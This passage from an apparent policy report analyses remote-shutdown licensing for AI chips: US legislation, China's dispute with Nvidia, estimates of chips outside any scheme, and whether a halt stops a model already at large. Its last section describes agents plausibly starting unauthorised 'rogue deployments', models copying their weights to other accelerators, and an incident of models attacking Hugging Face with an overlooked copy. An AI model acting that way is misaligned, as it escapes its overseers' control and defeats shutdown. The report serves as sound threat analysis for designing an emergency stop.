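Other parts of the amendment respond to the industry's commercial worries. The secretary would have to assess foreign chips' competitiveness every year, and could waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American companies and other conditions were met. The secretary would have to give Congress at least 30 days' notice of a waiver, with figures to justify it. The amendment does not direct the secretary to require location checks that need physical changes to hardware. Its duties fall on companies that design chips, not those that only manufacture them, and do not apply to chips in the United States. These limits may make the amendment easier for chipmakers to accept,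 but they also make it a poor basis for an emergency stop, which would have to reach American data centres.

### The defence bill

Supporters of the Chip Security Act want to pass it as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill. The House passed its version of the defence bill on 22 July 2026 by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The Senate had failed to begin debate on its own version on 14 July, when Democrats objected to military action involving Iran and to the bill's cost.

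Senate leaders nevertheless planned to include the Chip Security Act in a package of changes to their bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a press report published by Sen. Jim Banks' office. The report noted significant opposition in the technology industry. By November the Senate version contained the Act and two other measures on exports to China, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. One of those two measures would give Congress more say over exports of advanced chips, and the other would press allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China.

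Support for the measures grew that month after a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a customer suspected of diverting chips to China. The Republican speaker of the House and the Democratic leader both favoured adding chip restrictions to the final bill, Lau and colleagues reported, and lawmakers circulated revised wording. The Trump administration had contributed to the other two measures without endorsing them. Congress was still considering the Chip Security Act as of 4 December, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

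If negotiators keep the assessment in the 2025 Senate text, chipmakers could have to build ways of disabling smuggled chips within about three years. Huizenga's wording would require companies to help detect smuggled chips, but would not direct officials to require ways of disabling them. Neither version would require a licence check on the chips that American developers use domestically. Congress would need a different bill for that, and the industry would probably resist it more strongly than a tracking requirement.

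### Nvidia's position in December 2026

Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that Nvidia had deployed Fleet Intelligence to help detect and prevent smuggling (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). He said the company had also created posts for a chief compliance officer and a vice president of global intelligence, and its board had set up a committee to oversee national security and export controls. He said no company could stop smuggling alone, and promised to share information with the government.

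Huang's written statement does not mention kill switches, so it neither repeats nor withdraws the refusal of August 2025. He did say that the government sets policy and that Nvidia's responsibility is to comply fully. The company would presumably build a licence check if the law required one, but it could lobby against the law first, and it would have a strong commercial reason to. Huang also told the committee that the world's AI infrastructure should be built on American technology, and an off-switch that foreign buyers distrusted would make that harder to achieve.

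When asked about smuggling, Huang said, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). The Korea Times reported that he placed the problem "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer". A chipmaker that sells through such a chain may not know who ends up with its products. Tracking software installed by official partners will miss chips that the partners no longer hold. A licence check installed at the factory would stay with the chip, and the new owner would need renewals to keep the chip running.

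## China's challenge to Nvidia over tracking and remote shutdown

Foreign buyers may refuse a chip if they suspect that another government can turn it off. China's internet regulator publicly raised that suspicion on 31 July 2025, when it summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with US limits on exports to China. There is no public evidence that the H20 has an off-switch, but the episode shows how a government may react to the possibility of one.

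### The summons

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) claimed in a short notice that serious security problems had come to light in Nvidia's chips. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) reproduces the notice in English. The CAC cited calls by US lawmakers for exported chips to include tracking and location features, and said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking, location and remote shutdown was already mature. It told Nvidia to explain the risk of vulnerabilities and backdoors in the H20 and to submit supporting material.

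The notice cited China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. Each lets regulators summon a company when they find a significant risk. According to Geopolitechs, Chinese law does not usually treat a summons as a penalty, and the largest fine Nvidia faced under the provisions likely to apply was 500,000 yuan, or about $70,000.

When officials summoned Nvidia, they had not announced a formal cybersecurity review, which would have been a much greater threat. The CAC opened a review of Micron, an American memory chip maker, in March 2023 and ruled less than two months later that the company had failed. Some operators of critical infrastructure had to remove Micron's products, and other Chinese companies became wary of buying them.

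The notice did not name the American experts or describe any test of an H20. The Associated Press report *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) also attributed the claim to unnamed experts, and quoted Nvidia's denial that its chips had backdoors giving anyone "a remote way to access or control them". In December 2025, TRT World was still describing the regulator's questions and Nvidia's denial, and reported no finding against the company.

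The claim about tracking has held up better than the claim about shutdown. Nvidia later developed its optional software for locating chips. The public evidence shows that the company could build remote shutdown into its chips, but not that it had done so.

Nvidia could not easily prove its denial either. Documents and tests might satisfy the CAC about a chip's current firmware, but Nvidia could later sign a version that disabled the chip, perhaps on orders from the US government. An owner could decline to install that version, but would then miss security fixes too.

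American policy had made the suspicion more plausible. The White House's AI Action Plan, published the week before the summons, recommended exploring location verification to keep advanced chips out of "countries of concern". On 21 July, China's Ministry of State Security had warned that foreign manufacturers might build backdoors into chips and use special signals to control devices remotely. It suggested using domestically developed chips and operating systems for the most sensitive posts.

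### From warnings to import limits

The day after the summons, a commentary in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, called on Nvidia to provide convincing proof that its chips were secure. On 10 August, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster argued that the H20 was neither safe nor advanced and that consumers could choose not to buy it.

Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported on 12 August that the authorities had also privately sent notices to a range of companies discouraging use of the H20. They advised most strongly against using it for government and national security work, whether by state enterprises or private companies.

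On 15 September, China's market regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the conditions attached to its purchase of Mellanox, a networking company (Chan, 2025, *Nvidia violated antimonopoly laws, China says*). Two days later, the *Financial Times* reported that the CAC had told large technology companies, including ByteDance and Alibaba, to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. In October, the newspaper reported that customs officers were checking shipments at major ports to enforce the restrictions. Both *Financial Times* reports relied on unnamed sources.

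In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell the H200, a more powerful chip in the Hopper family, to approved Chinese customers. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists several conditions in the licensing rule that followed in January. For example, shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the number sold to US customers for domestic use, and a third party had to test the chips in the United States. The testing was meant to verify performance and security, but sending the chips through the United States might not reassure a buyer who already feared tampering.

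China let in few of the nearly 880,000 chips that the US had approved by May 2026. In July a US commerce official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries under Chinese import licences in August. Most of the chips that each company's US licence allowed it to buy had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

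By November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval, according to two people cited in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the quarter ending 25 October. She did not say why or whether the halt was permanent, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

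The figures for sales and stock in Hong Kong are hard to reconcile. At an assumed price of $30,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would buy about 80,000 H200s, whereas 600,000 would cost $18 billion. Nvidia may have recorded some sales in other quarters or not recorded them yet, or the unnamed sources may have overestimated the stock. It is clearer that China let in far fewer chips than the United States had licensed.

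### Security concern or industrial policy

There is good evidence that China's concern was partly about security. US lawmakers were proposing to track chips, and Nvidia was developing a way to locate them. The August notices were strictest for government and security work, where a backdoor would do the most harm. A government that only wanted to help Chinese chipmakers would have had less reason to draw that distinction.

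China's treatment of the H200 looks more like industrial policy. In July 2026 Chinese officials reportedly told companies that they could buy limited numbers of the chips for training models, while Beijing wanted them to prefer Chinese processors for running models. CNA notes that Chinese alternatives had yet to match the H200, which makes it useful for training. Allowing a foreign chip only where domestic ones fall short is a sensible way to build an industry, but it makes less sense as protection against a remote shutdown, which could ruin a training run as easily as interrupt a finished model.

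Chinese companies also kept buying from Nvidia where they could. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent reportedly ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a less powerful model that US rules allow, with a combined list price above $35 billion. In November, the foreign ministry was asked about reports that Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does defence research, had obtained several H200s. The ministry's spokeswoman said she did not know of the case, according to Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026).

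Trade politics probably affected the timing. The summons came days after US–China trade talks in Stockholm, as Chen noted in *For Nvidia* (2025), and about two weeks after Washington lifted its ban on the H20. The antitrust finding came during further talks in Madrid, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Targets Nvidia Over 2020 Deal, Straining Trade Talks* (2025). National pride may have mattered too. China turned against the chip after "insulting" remarks by the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, according to an August 2025 *Financial Times* headline in a Hoover Institution press digest (2025). The digest also lists a report that Chinese cities were aiming for 70 per cent self-sufficiency in AI chips.

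Fear of dependence fits both explanations, since a country that makes its own chips is safer from both remote shutdown and export bans. But an export ban stops only future deliveries, while an off-switch would stop the chips a country already has. China has already experienced export bans, including one on the H20 that lasted about three months in 2025. Beijing would therefore probably have restricted American chips even if Nvidia could have proved they had no off-switch, so the lost H200 sales are a poor measure of what adding an off-switch would cost a chipmaker.

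### How one state's control shrinks the stop

If one government could halt chips around the world, buyers in other countries would have a reason to choose chips it could not halt. The emergency stop would then not work on the machines of buyers who switched.

How many buyers would switch depends on what they fear losing and how good the alternative is. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a foreign government will permanently stop its chips halfway through their useful life. Its expected loss is 5 per cent of the chips' work, so it should choose a chip without the lock only if it can get at least 95 per cent as much work for the same money. Now suppose a shutdown would harm a defence ministry ten times as much as the lost computing alone. The ministry's expected loss is equivalent to half the chips' work, so it might accept a rival chip that was only half as good.

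Prices in China suggest that many companies there are closer to the first case. By the end of October 2026, sellers on the unofficial market were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. Scarcity explains the rise, but buyers who took the backdoor allegations very seriously would not have paid so much. The Chinese state did more to keep the chips out than companies' own caution did.

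A government that restricts chip exports can also reduce the reach of its own emergency stop. Chinese developers have been renting American chips in other countries' data centres, where a US licensing authority could have halted them. The Commerce Department's rule of 16 November is meant to end these rentals. If it works, more Chinese AI development will presumably move to Chinese chips, which no American authority could license. Keeping American chips from a rival therefore conflicts with an emergency stop that works only if the rival uses them.

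The loss of coverage could also lead to further losses. Suppose 40 per cent of new accelerators go to buyers outside the controlling state, and half of those accelerators are chips without the lock. The stop would still cover 80 per cent of new chips, but rival chipmakers could spend the revenue from the other 20 per cent on better products and attract more buyers. The chips without the lock would also all be in countries where the controlling state could not send inspectors or cut the power.

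### Buyers outside China

In a November 2026 column in India's business press, Sharma argued that a remote shutdown could undermine a country's technological sovereignty. For example, a manufacturer might have to switch off chips in an active defence system to satisfy export-control conditions. He also warned that the next batch of chips on the world market might contain a kill switch without customers knowing, but offered no evidence that any company planned this. His column does not show that the Indian government shares these concerns.

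Sharma noted that buyers have some influence through licensing and purchase agreements. An Indian ministry could, for example, demand a contractual promise that its chips have no off-switch. That would help against a dishonest seller, but less against a foreign government that could legally override the contract.

In March 2025, politicians and commentators in several European countries similarly asked whether the United States could remotely disable the F-35 fighter aircraft it had sold to allies. The Pentagon's F-35 office replied that the aircraft had no kill switch. Critics pointed out that the United States could still ground the fleet, though more slowly, by withholding spare parts and software updates. The dispute is only indirect evidence about AI chips, but it suggests that close allies could also distrust an American off-switch.

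In May 2025, the United Arab Emirates agreed with Washington to build a very large AI campus in Abu Dhabi and, in exchange for access to chips, promised strong protections against the diversion of American technology. This is a weaker commitment than consenting to remote shutdown, but it suggests that a buyer with no comparable alternative supplier may tolerate considerable outside control.

The November rule extends US licence requirements to shipments of advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reported that US officials saw a high risk that the chips would be diverted through those countries to China. Overseas data centres that serve Chinese AI companies have 90 days to obtain licences, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to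 AI chips*. Governments that have just seen Washington change the terms of sale for their companies might reasonably expect it to use an off-switch for similar purposes.

### Designs that might reassure foreign buyers

Publishing the lock's design, as the FlexHEG proposal suggests, would help address the Chinese state security ministry's concern about hidden backdoors, if inspectors could also check that finished chips matched the design. It would not resolve the CAC's complaint about remote shutdown, because the published design would confirm that the chip could be shut down remotely.

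Several states could instead share the licensing keys, but Washington would then have to give China a say over American data centres. The current US administration seems unlikely to agree. Trump said at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

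A third arrangement would give each country its own licensing authority. Chips sold in China would check licences against a Chinese public key, and only Beijing would hold the matching private key. Washington could not stop those chips by withholding licences, so Chinese buyers would have less reason to avoid them. However, the public key would have to be built into the circuits, as in Petrie's security blocks, because otherwise Nvidia could sign a firmware update that replaced it with an American key.

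Local control would keep more chips in the scheme, but no single authority could halt them all. If five authorities each had an independent 90 per cent chance of agreeing to a halt in time, there would be only a 59 per cent chance that all five agreed. An authority could also keep licensing a system that the others considered dangerous. Local control would work best when governments agreed about the danger and needed a quick way to stop companies in their own territory.

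Chinese ministries' statements on chips in November 2026 concerned export controls, not these designs. The foreign ministry called the controls "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua. That objection would apply to any licence issued in Washington, whether or not the design was public. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures to protect China's "national sovereignty, security and development interests". A local authority could meet the concern about sovereignty, but China would still want its own chip industry.

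In July Beijing had also denounced the plan to add the Chip Security Act and two related measures to the US defence bill, calling the measures a threat to global supply chains, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026).

If Beijing required a licence check on exported accelerators and kept the keys, buyers in India or Europe would have the same reason to distrust Chinese chips as Chinese buyers have to distrust American ones. China's state security ministry was not proposing such a check when it recommended "controllable" domestic chips. It meant chips free from foreign control.

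### The US–China dialogue

The two governments now have a forum where they could discuss a shared stop. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said the countries were setting up a direct channel to warn each other promptly of serious AI incidents. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026).

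The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, but did not mention AI chips, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Bessent said the next day that both leaders had agreed humans must be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

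None of these announcements included a promise to halt chips or share keys. If each country had its own licensing authority, one government could still use the incident channel to ask the other to stop issuing licences. The government receiving the request would have to decide quickly whether its rival was reporting a real danger or trying to shut down a competitor's data centres.

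## Counting the chips an emergency stop would miss

Even if a law required a licence check on all new AI chips, the licensing authority couldn't halt chips sold earlier, chips from makers outside the law's reach, or ordinary computers that can run AI models.

### How much AI hardware there is

The most detailed public estimates are in *AI Chip Sales*, a database that the research institute Epoch AI compiles from company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. It measures computing power in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit calculations by the H100's. A Google TPU v7 chip, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s. Most of the database's 90 per cent ranges run from about two-thirds to one and a half times the central estimate. The figures are most reliable for Nvidia and least reliable for Amazon.

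By the end of 2025, the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Their total computing power was probably also about 20 million H100-equivalents. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, but the estimates then available included only about 1.5 million for the last quarter of 2025. Voronoi's *Ranked* implies about 4.5 million for the full quarter, which would bring the total to at least 18 million.

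Nvidia's chips provide about two-thirds of the world's AI computing power. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. Epoch AI estimated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71 per cent of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

Capacity has grown very fast, though growth may be slowing. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months (90 per cent range: six to eight months). In October it found that the capacity sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, compared with about sixfold a year in 2023. Epoch AI saw some signs of a further slowdown, but they were not statistically significant.

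### The share of old chips

Suppose a law requires a licence check on every accelerator sold after a certain date. If the world's stock of computing power doubles every *d* months and no chips retire, the share without the check after *m* months is:

share without a licence check = 2^(−*m*/*d*)

The growth estimates mostly describe quarterly sales, but when sales grow steadily for several years, the stock of chips eventually grows at the same rate. The table shows the result for four doubling times. The ten-month row matches an older Epoch AI estimate that the computing power of Nvidia's chips had grown 2.3-fold a year since 2019. The 18-month row shows what would happen if growth slowed sharply.

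| Stock doubles every | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 30% | 9% | 3% |
| 9 months | 40% | 16% | 6% |
| 10 months | 44% | 19% | 8% |
| 18 months | 63% | 40% | 25% |

The best current estimate is that the world's AI computing power doubles every nine months, so the old chips would provide about a sixth of it two years after the law took effect. They would be a much larger share of all chips, because new chips are more powerful. Epoch estimates that performance per chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year. Doubling every nine months means computing power grows about 2.5-fold a year, so the number of chips would grow only about 1.56-fold a year, and old chips would still be 41 per cent of the total after two years. This larger share is the relevant one for an authority that had to find, update or inspect the old chips.

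The formula also assumes that every new chip has the check. If only a share *c* of new capacity has it, the uncovered share is:

share without a licence check = (1 − *c*) + *c* × 2^(−*m*/*d*)

With 90 per cent of new capacity covered and a nine-month doubling time, the uncovered share would be 24 per cent after two years and 16 per cent after three. It would never fall below 10 per cent. After about 31 months, the new chips without the check would have more computing power than all the old ones.

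### Why the number matters more than the share

The uncovered share shrinks as the total grows, even though the old chips remain. Suppose the stock was 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and doubles every nine months, and the law takes effect at the start of 2028. By then the world would have about 127 million H100-equivalents without a licence check. Two years later, those same 127 million would make up only 16 per cent of the total.

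A low share is much less reassuring if the danger comes from a small cluster, which may be enough to run a finished model, than if it comes from a training run that needs a large part of the world's newest chips. The 127 million would be enough for 12,700 clusters of 10,000 H100s each, the amount of unauthorised use that Petrie's security blocks are meant to prevent. Even if firmware updates added the check to 99 per cent of the old capacity, the remaining 1 per cent would be about 1.3 million H100-equivalents. That is more than Chinese companies had at the end of 2025. Epoch put their total at roughly 1.16 million, excluding smuggled chips and computing abroad, according to Chip Briefing's *Weekly*.

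Delay is therefore expensive. Each nine months that the law is late would double the number of H100-equivalents permanently outside it.

Chips take years to wear out or become uneconomic. Epoch studied leading chips from Nvidia's V100 onward and found that the median time from a chip's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years, with individual chips ranging from 2.3 to 4.5. A chip too slow for frontier training can still run a finished model, and Epoch thinks many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in service.

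Most of the old stock would also be quite new when the law took effect. If total computing power doubles every nine months, half of what exists at any moment was sold in the previous nine months. If every chip lasted six years, more than half the old stock would still be working five years after the law took effect.

### Smuggled chips

China has obtained large numbers of Nvidia chips in breach of US export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about 3 per cent of the world's stock and a third of China's.

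Epoch combined two methods. In the first, it added up the diversions alleged in indictments and press investigations, for a total of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then lowered the total to account for false allegations and chips that never arrived, and raised it to account for undetected smuggling. This gave a central estimate of about 530,000. In the second, it multiplied the number of sellers on China's unofficial market by the amount each sold and added an allowance for chips that bypassed those sellers. This gave about 700,000.

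The largest uncertainty is how much smuggling investigators miss. Epoch assumed that investigators had found about a quarter of the smuggling, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent. It based this partly on studies that suggest detection rates of 25 per cent for tax evasion and 33 per cent for corporate fraud, but the rate for chip smuggling could easily be different.

Earlier estimates are similar but provide little independent support. CNAS (2025) estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, used that figure to project a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch also borrowed part of CNAS's method.

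Trade statistics are a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Epoch considers this consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At the price implied by the largest US prosecution, about $17,700 per H100-equivalent, the $3.2 billion gap equals about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Customs records can disagree for innocent reasons, so the gap is only suggestive evidence of smuggling.

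In that prosecution, the US Justice Department accused employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips through another company. In the indictment, prosecutors explicitly claim that $510 million of servers reached China, though other passages suggest they think at least half the chips did. A much smaller case, involving a company called Hao Global, ended in a plea deal that indicated 1,776 H100s had reached China.

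The evidence about Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is less settled. Press investigators found that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 after inspections raised concerns, Mollman reported. Jensen Huang told senators on 3 December 2026 that the chips often stayed in boxes for weeks or months before anyone set them up, and that Megaspeed seemed not to want Nvidia to look in every box. He said Nvidia had no proof that Megaspeed had smuggled chips, according to The Korea Times. The Justice Department is investigating.

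Nvidia had previously said it had found no evidence of chips being diverted to China. Huang acknowledged at the same hearing that computers containing Nvidia chips had been smuggled there. This makes it hard to dispute that smuggling happens, but he gave no figure that would help narrow the estimates.

### What licensing would do to a smuggled chip

A smuggled chip that needs renewed licences would stop when its licences ran out, unless someone kept obtaining new ones. The smuggler might leave a front company in Singapore to request licences and forward them to China. To stop that chip alone, the authority would have to discover that it was no longer in Singapore. But in a general halt, the authority would refuse the front company along with everyone else, and the smuggled chip would stop even if nobody knew where it was.

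The licence check would therefore be more useful against smuggled chips in an emergency than in ordinary enforcement of export controls. But a smuggled chip's new owner would have years to attack it in private, and a seller could charge more for an unlocked one.

An emergency stop would not affect smuggled chips that lack the check. None of the chips in Epoch's estimate have it, and their owners would have no reason to install an update that let a foreign authority stop them. If new chips needed licences, old ones would become more valuable to anyone who wanted to avoid the authority, which would give smugglers a reason to buy them from lawful owners.

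### Chips made outside the scheme

Huawei is the largest Chinese designer of accelerators. Epoch AI estimates that it produced about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, equivalent to about 530,000 H100s. Epoch AI warns against taking the error ranges too literally because it has no revenue figures for Huawei. In the last quarter of 2025, Huawei accounted for about 3 per cent of the computing power shipped by the five largest designers.

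Chinese AI chips come from a separate manufacturing chain, and Beijing has strong reasons not to let a foreign authority control them. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. So Chinese chips are a minor gap if the aim is to stop the largest training runs, but a serious one if the danger is a finished model running in China. The gap may widen. Epoch AI's *Methodology* now covers a second Chinese designer, Cambricon, and Chip Briefing reported a forecast that Huawei, ByteDance and Alibaba would spend $111 billion on data centres and other AI investments in 2026.

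American cloud companies also design accelerators, mostly for their own data centres. Google's are the most important. Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s and double the previous quarter's capacity. US law could easily cover these chips, but a rule about exports or sales would miss any that Google kept for itself in the United States.

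The licence check is also weaker when a company designs and operates its own chips. Nvidia's customers can't sign their own firmware, but if Google signed the firmware for chips in its own buildings, it could approve a version without the check. To prevent this, the authority would need a second signature on every firmware release, regular inspections, or a check built into the circuits.

The last gap is hardware not sold as AI accelerators, including gaming cards, workstation cards and ordinary processors. Epoch's totals exclude it, and there is no good estimate of how much AI work it could do. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) gives one sign of its use by counting citations of chips in open AI research papers. Citations of Apple's consumer machines rose from 741 in 2025 to 998 in 2026, more than double AMD's 472. Air Street, an investor, thought this probably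 reflected people running models locally rather than training frontier ones.

Buyers might also assemble a great deal of computing power from large numbers of less powerful cards that fall below the export limits. Chinese internet companies, for example, have reportedly ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards. A licensing scheme that covered only export-controlled chips would miss these cards. Extending licences to every gaming card would close some of the gap, but would also expose many more homes and businesses to a mistaken halt.

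### Updating, buying back or retiring old chips

A firmware update is the cheapest way to cover old chips, if the hardware supports one. A few companies own most of the capacity, so regulators could reach it through them. If the five largest American owners still held 71 per cent of the stock in 2028 and updated all their chips, the uncovered amount in the earlier example would fall from 127 million to 37 million H100-equivalents. This is the best case, since some of their chips may be too old or too different to update.

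Governments could buy back chips that can't be updated securely. Nvidia's A100, from the Ampere generation, is an obvious candidate because it lacks the stronger secure start-up of later chips. Epoch's figures imply sales of about 1 million A100s and A800s (a version for China) in 2022 and 2023, at around $12,000 each. Buying them all back at the original price would cost about $12 billion, and chips sold before 2022 would add to that. The buyback would remove about 320,000 H100-equivalents, roughly what the industry shipped in a week at the end of 2025. Bringing the law forward by a week would therefore prevent the sale of about as much computing power outside the scheme.

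Newer chips would cost far more. The same data show about 4.3 million H100s and H200s sold by late October 2025, worth about $108 billion new. Buying them all back at half price, or about $12,500 a chip, would cost $54 billion. It would also attract the wrong sellers. A law-abiding company replacing its old machines would accept that price, but a smuggler would refuse, because sellers on China's unofficial market were recently asking more than $110,000 a chip for servers with H200s.

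Owners will retire some chips without being paid to. Nvidia's B200 does about three times as much computing per watt as the A100, so an owner short of electricity has a good reason to replace old chips. But the owner may sell them rather than scrap them, and they could end up with someone harder to find. Requiring owners to destroy retired accelerators or report each buyer would help prevent this. Regulators could also offer owners a discount on licensed chips for trading in unlicensed ones.

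### Keeping a register

A register would record each chip's identity, owner and location. It couldn't stop a chip that has no licence check, but an authority could use it to find which building to inspect or disconnect from the power. The Megaspeed case shows how this might work. Comparing imports with the chips found on site revealed that about 50,000 were unaccounted for.

Public information would be a useful start to the count. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in September 2026 that its survey covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI computing power. A regulator could visit all 86, but the other 56 per cent of computing power would be harder to trace because much of it is probably spread over smaller sites.

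The register would need manufacturers' serial numbers rather than sales estimates. Ten thousand chips are 0.05 per cent of 20 million, far too few to notice in figures with errors as large as Epoch's. Even with serial numbers, inspectors would have to open boxes and test some chips by having them sign a nonce, because an owner could put a false label on an empty case.

The register would work best if it recorded chips as they left the factory. Adding older chips later would depend on owners declaring them, which owners of smuggled chips would not do. An amnesty might persuade some of them, but an owner who wanted to avoid an emergency stop would have little reason to accept it.

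### Agreement among the manufacturers

New chips without a licence check are easier to prevent, because very few companies can make advanced accelerators. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes nearly all of them. If TSMC refused to make accelerators without the check, the requirement would apply to chips designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD alike, including those the designers keep for themselves. None of these companies would lose customers to another by complying.

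The rule could also apply to companies that make memory or chipmaking machines. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the high-bandwidth memory that accelerators need. A designer that moved production away from TSMC would still need that memory, so the three companies could refuse to supply it for chips without the check. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, but applying the rule there would be less useful because its machines make many kinds of chip for years after it sells them.

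The companies would need governments to set the rule. Competition law might bar them from agreeing to refuse orders, and any company that kept to a voluntary agreement could lose business to one that did not. Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and the Netherlands would have to agree on which chips counted as accelerators. TSMC also makes chips for phones and many other products, so someone would have to examine each design to confirm that it contained a working check.

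An agreement of this kind would not bind Huawei's manufacturers. Its members could try to limit Huawei's output by withholding memory and equipment, as export controls already do, but this would make it harder to persuade China to join. The agreement would also not affect chips already sold. If it took effect in 2028 and covered 90 per cent of new capacity, the total capacity without a licence check would still grow from 127 million to about 318 million H100-equivalents in three years. Chips made after the agreement began would account for 60 per cent of that larger total.

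## Judging whether a halt would stop a model already at large

A chip halt stops the accelerators that need licences. Its effect on a dangerous model depends on where the model is running when the licences expire and on what the model has already done. An AI agent's model runs on accelerators and writes commands, which other computers, often without accelerators, carry out. The halt stops the model from writing new commands but leaves those other computers running.

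### Four cases

| Case | What a chip halt does | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A model misbehaves on its developer's own chips | Stops every copy there, including any the developer has overlooked | The stored weights |
| Someone, or the model itself, has copied the weights to rented or stolen accelerators | Stops the copies on licensed chips, if the authority refuses those licences | The stored weights, and copies on any chips outside the halt |
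| The model runs on hardware without a licence check | Nothing directly | The running model |
| An attack causes damage after the model has stopped | Prevents new commands | Programs, stolen passwords and altered systems |

A halt is most reliable on the developer's own chips, but a willing developer can usually stop a model there faster by ending the programs that run it. The chip halt is useful if the developer refuses or doesn't know about every copy. The second case is realistic. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, assessed agents inside Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*. It found that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which a model runs without the company's permission. An agent could have a motive even without a wish to survive. As 80,000 Hours' *Landmark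 new METR report* explains, developers train agents to pursue their tasks very aggressively, and more computing power helps with most tasks.

OpenAI had trouble finding every copy after its models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's technical report on the incident says staff had reported shutting down all work involving the main model's family by 23 July. They then found another version, which they shut down on 29 July. If all OpenAI's chips had needed weekly licences, with none in reserve, a halt ordered on 20 July would have stopped that version by 27 July without anyone knowing it existed, but it would also have stopped all the company's services.

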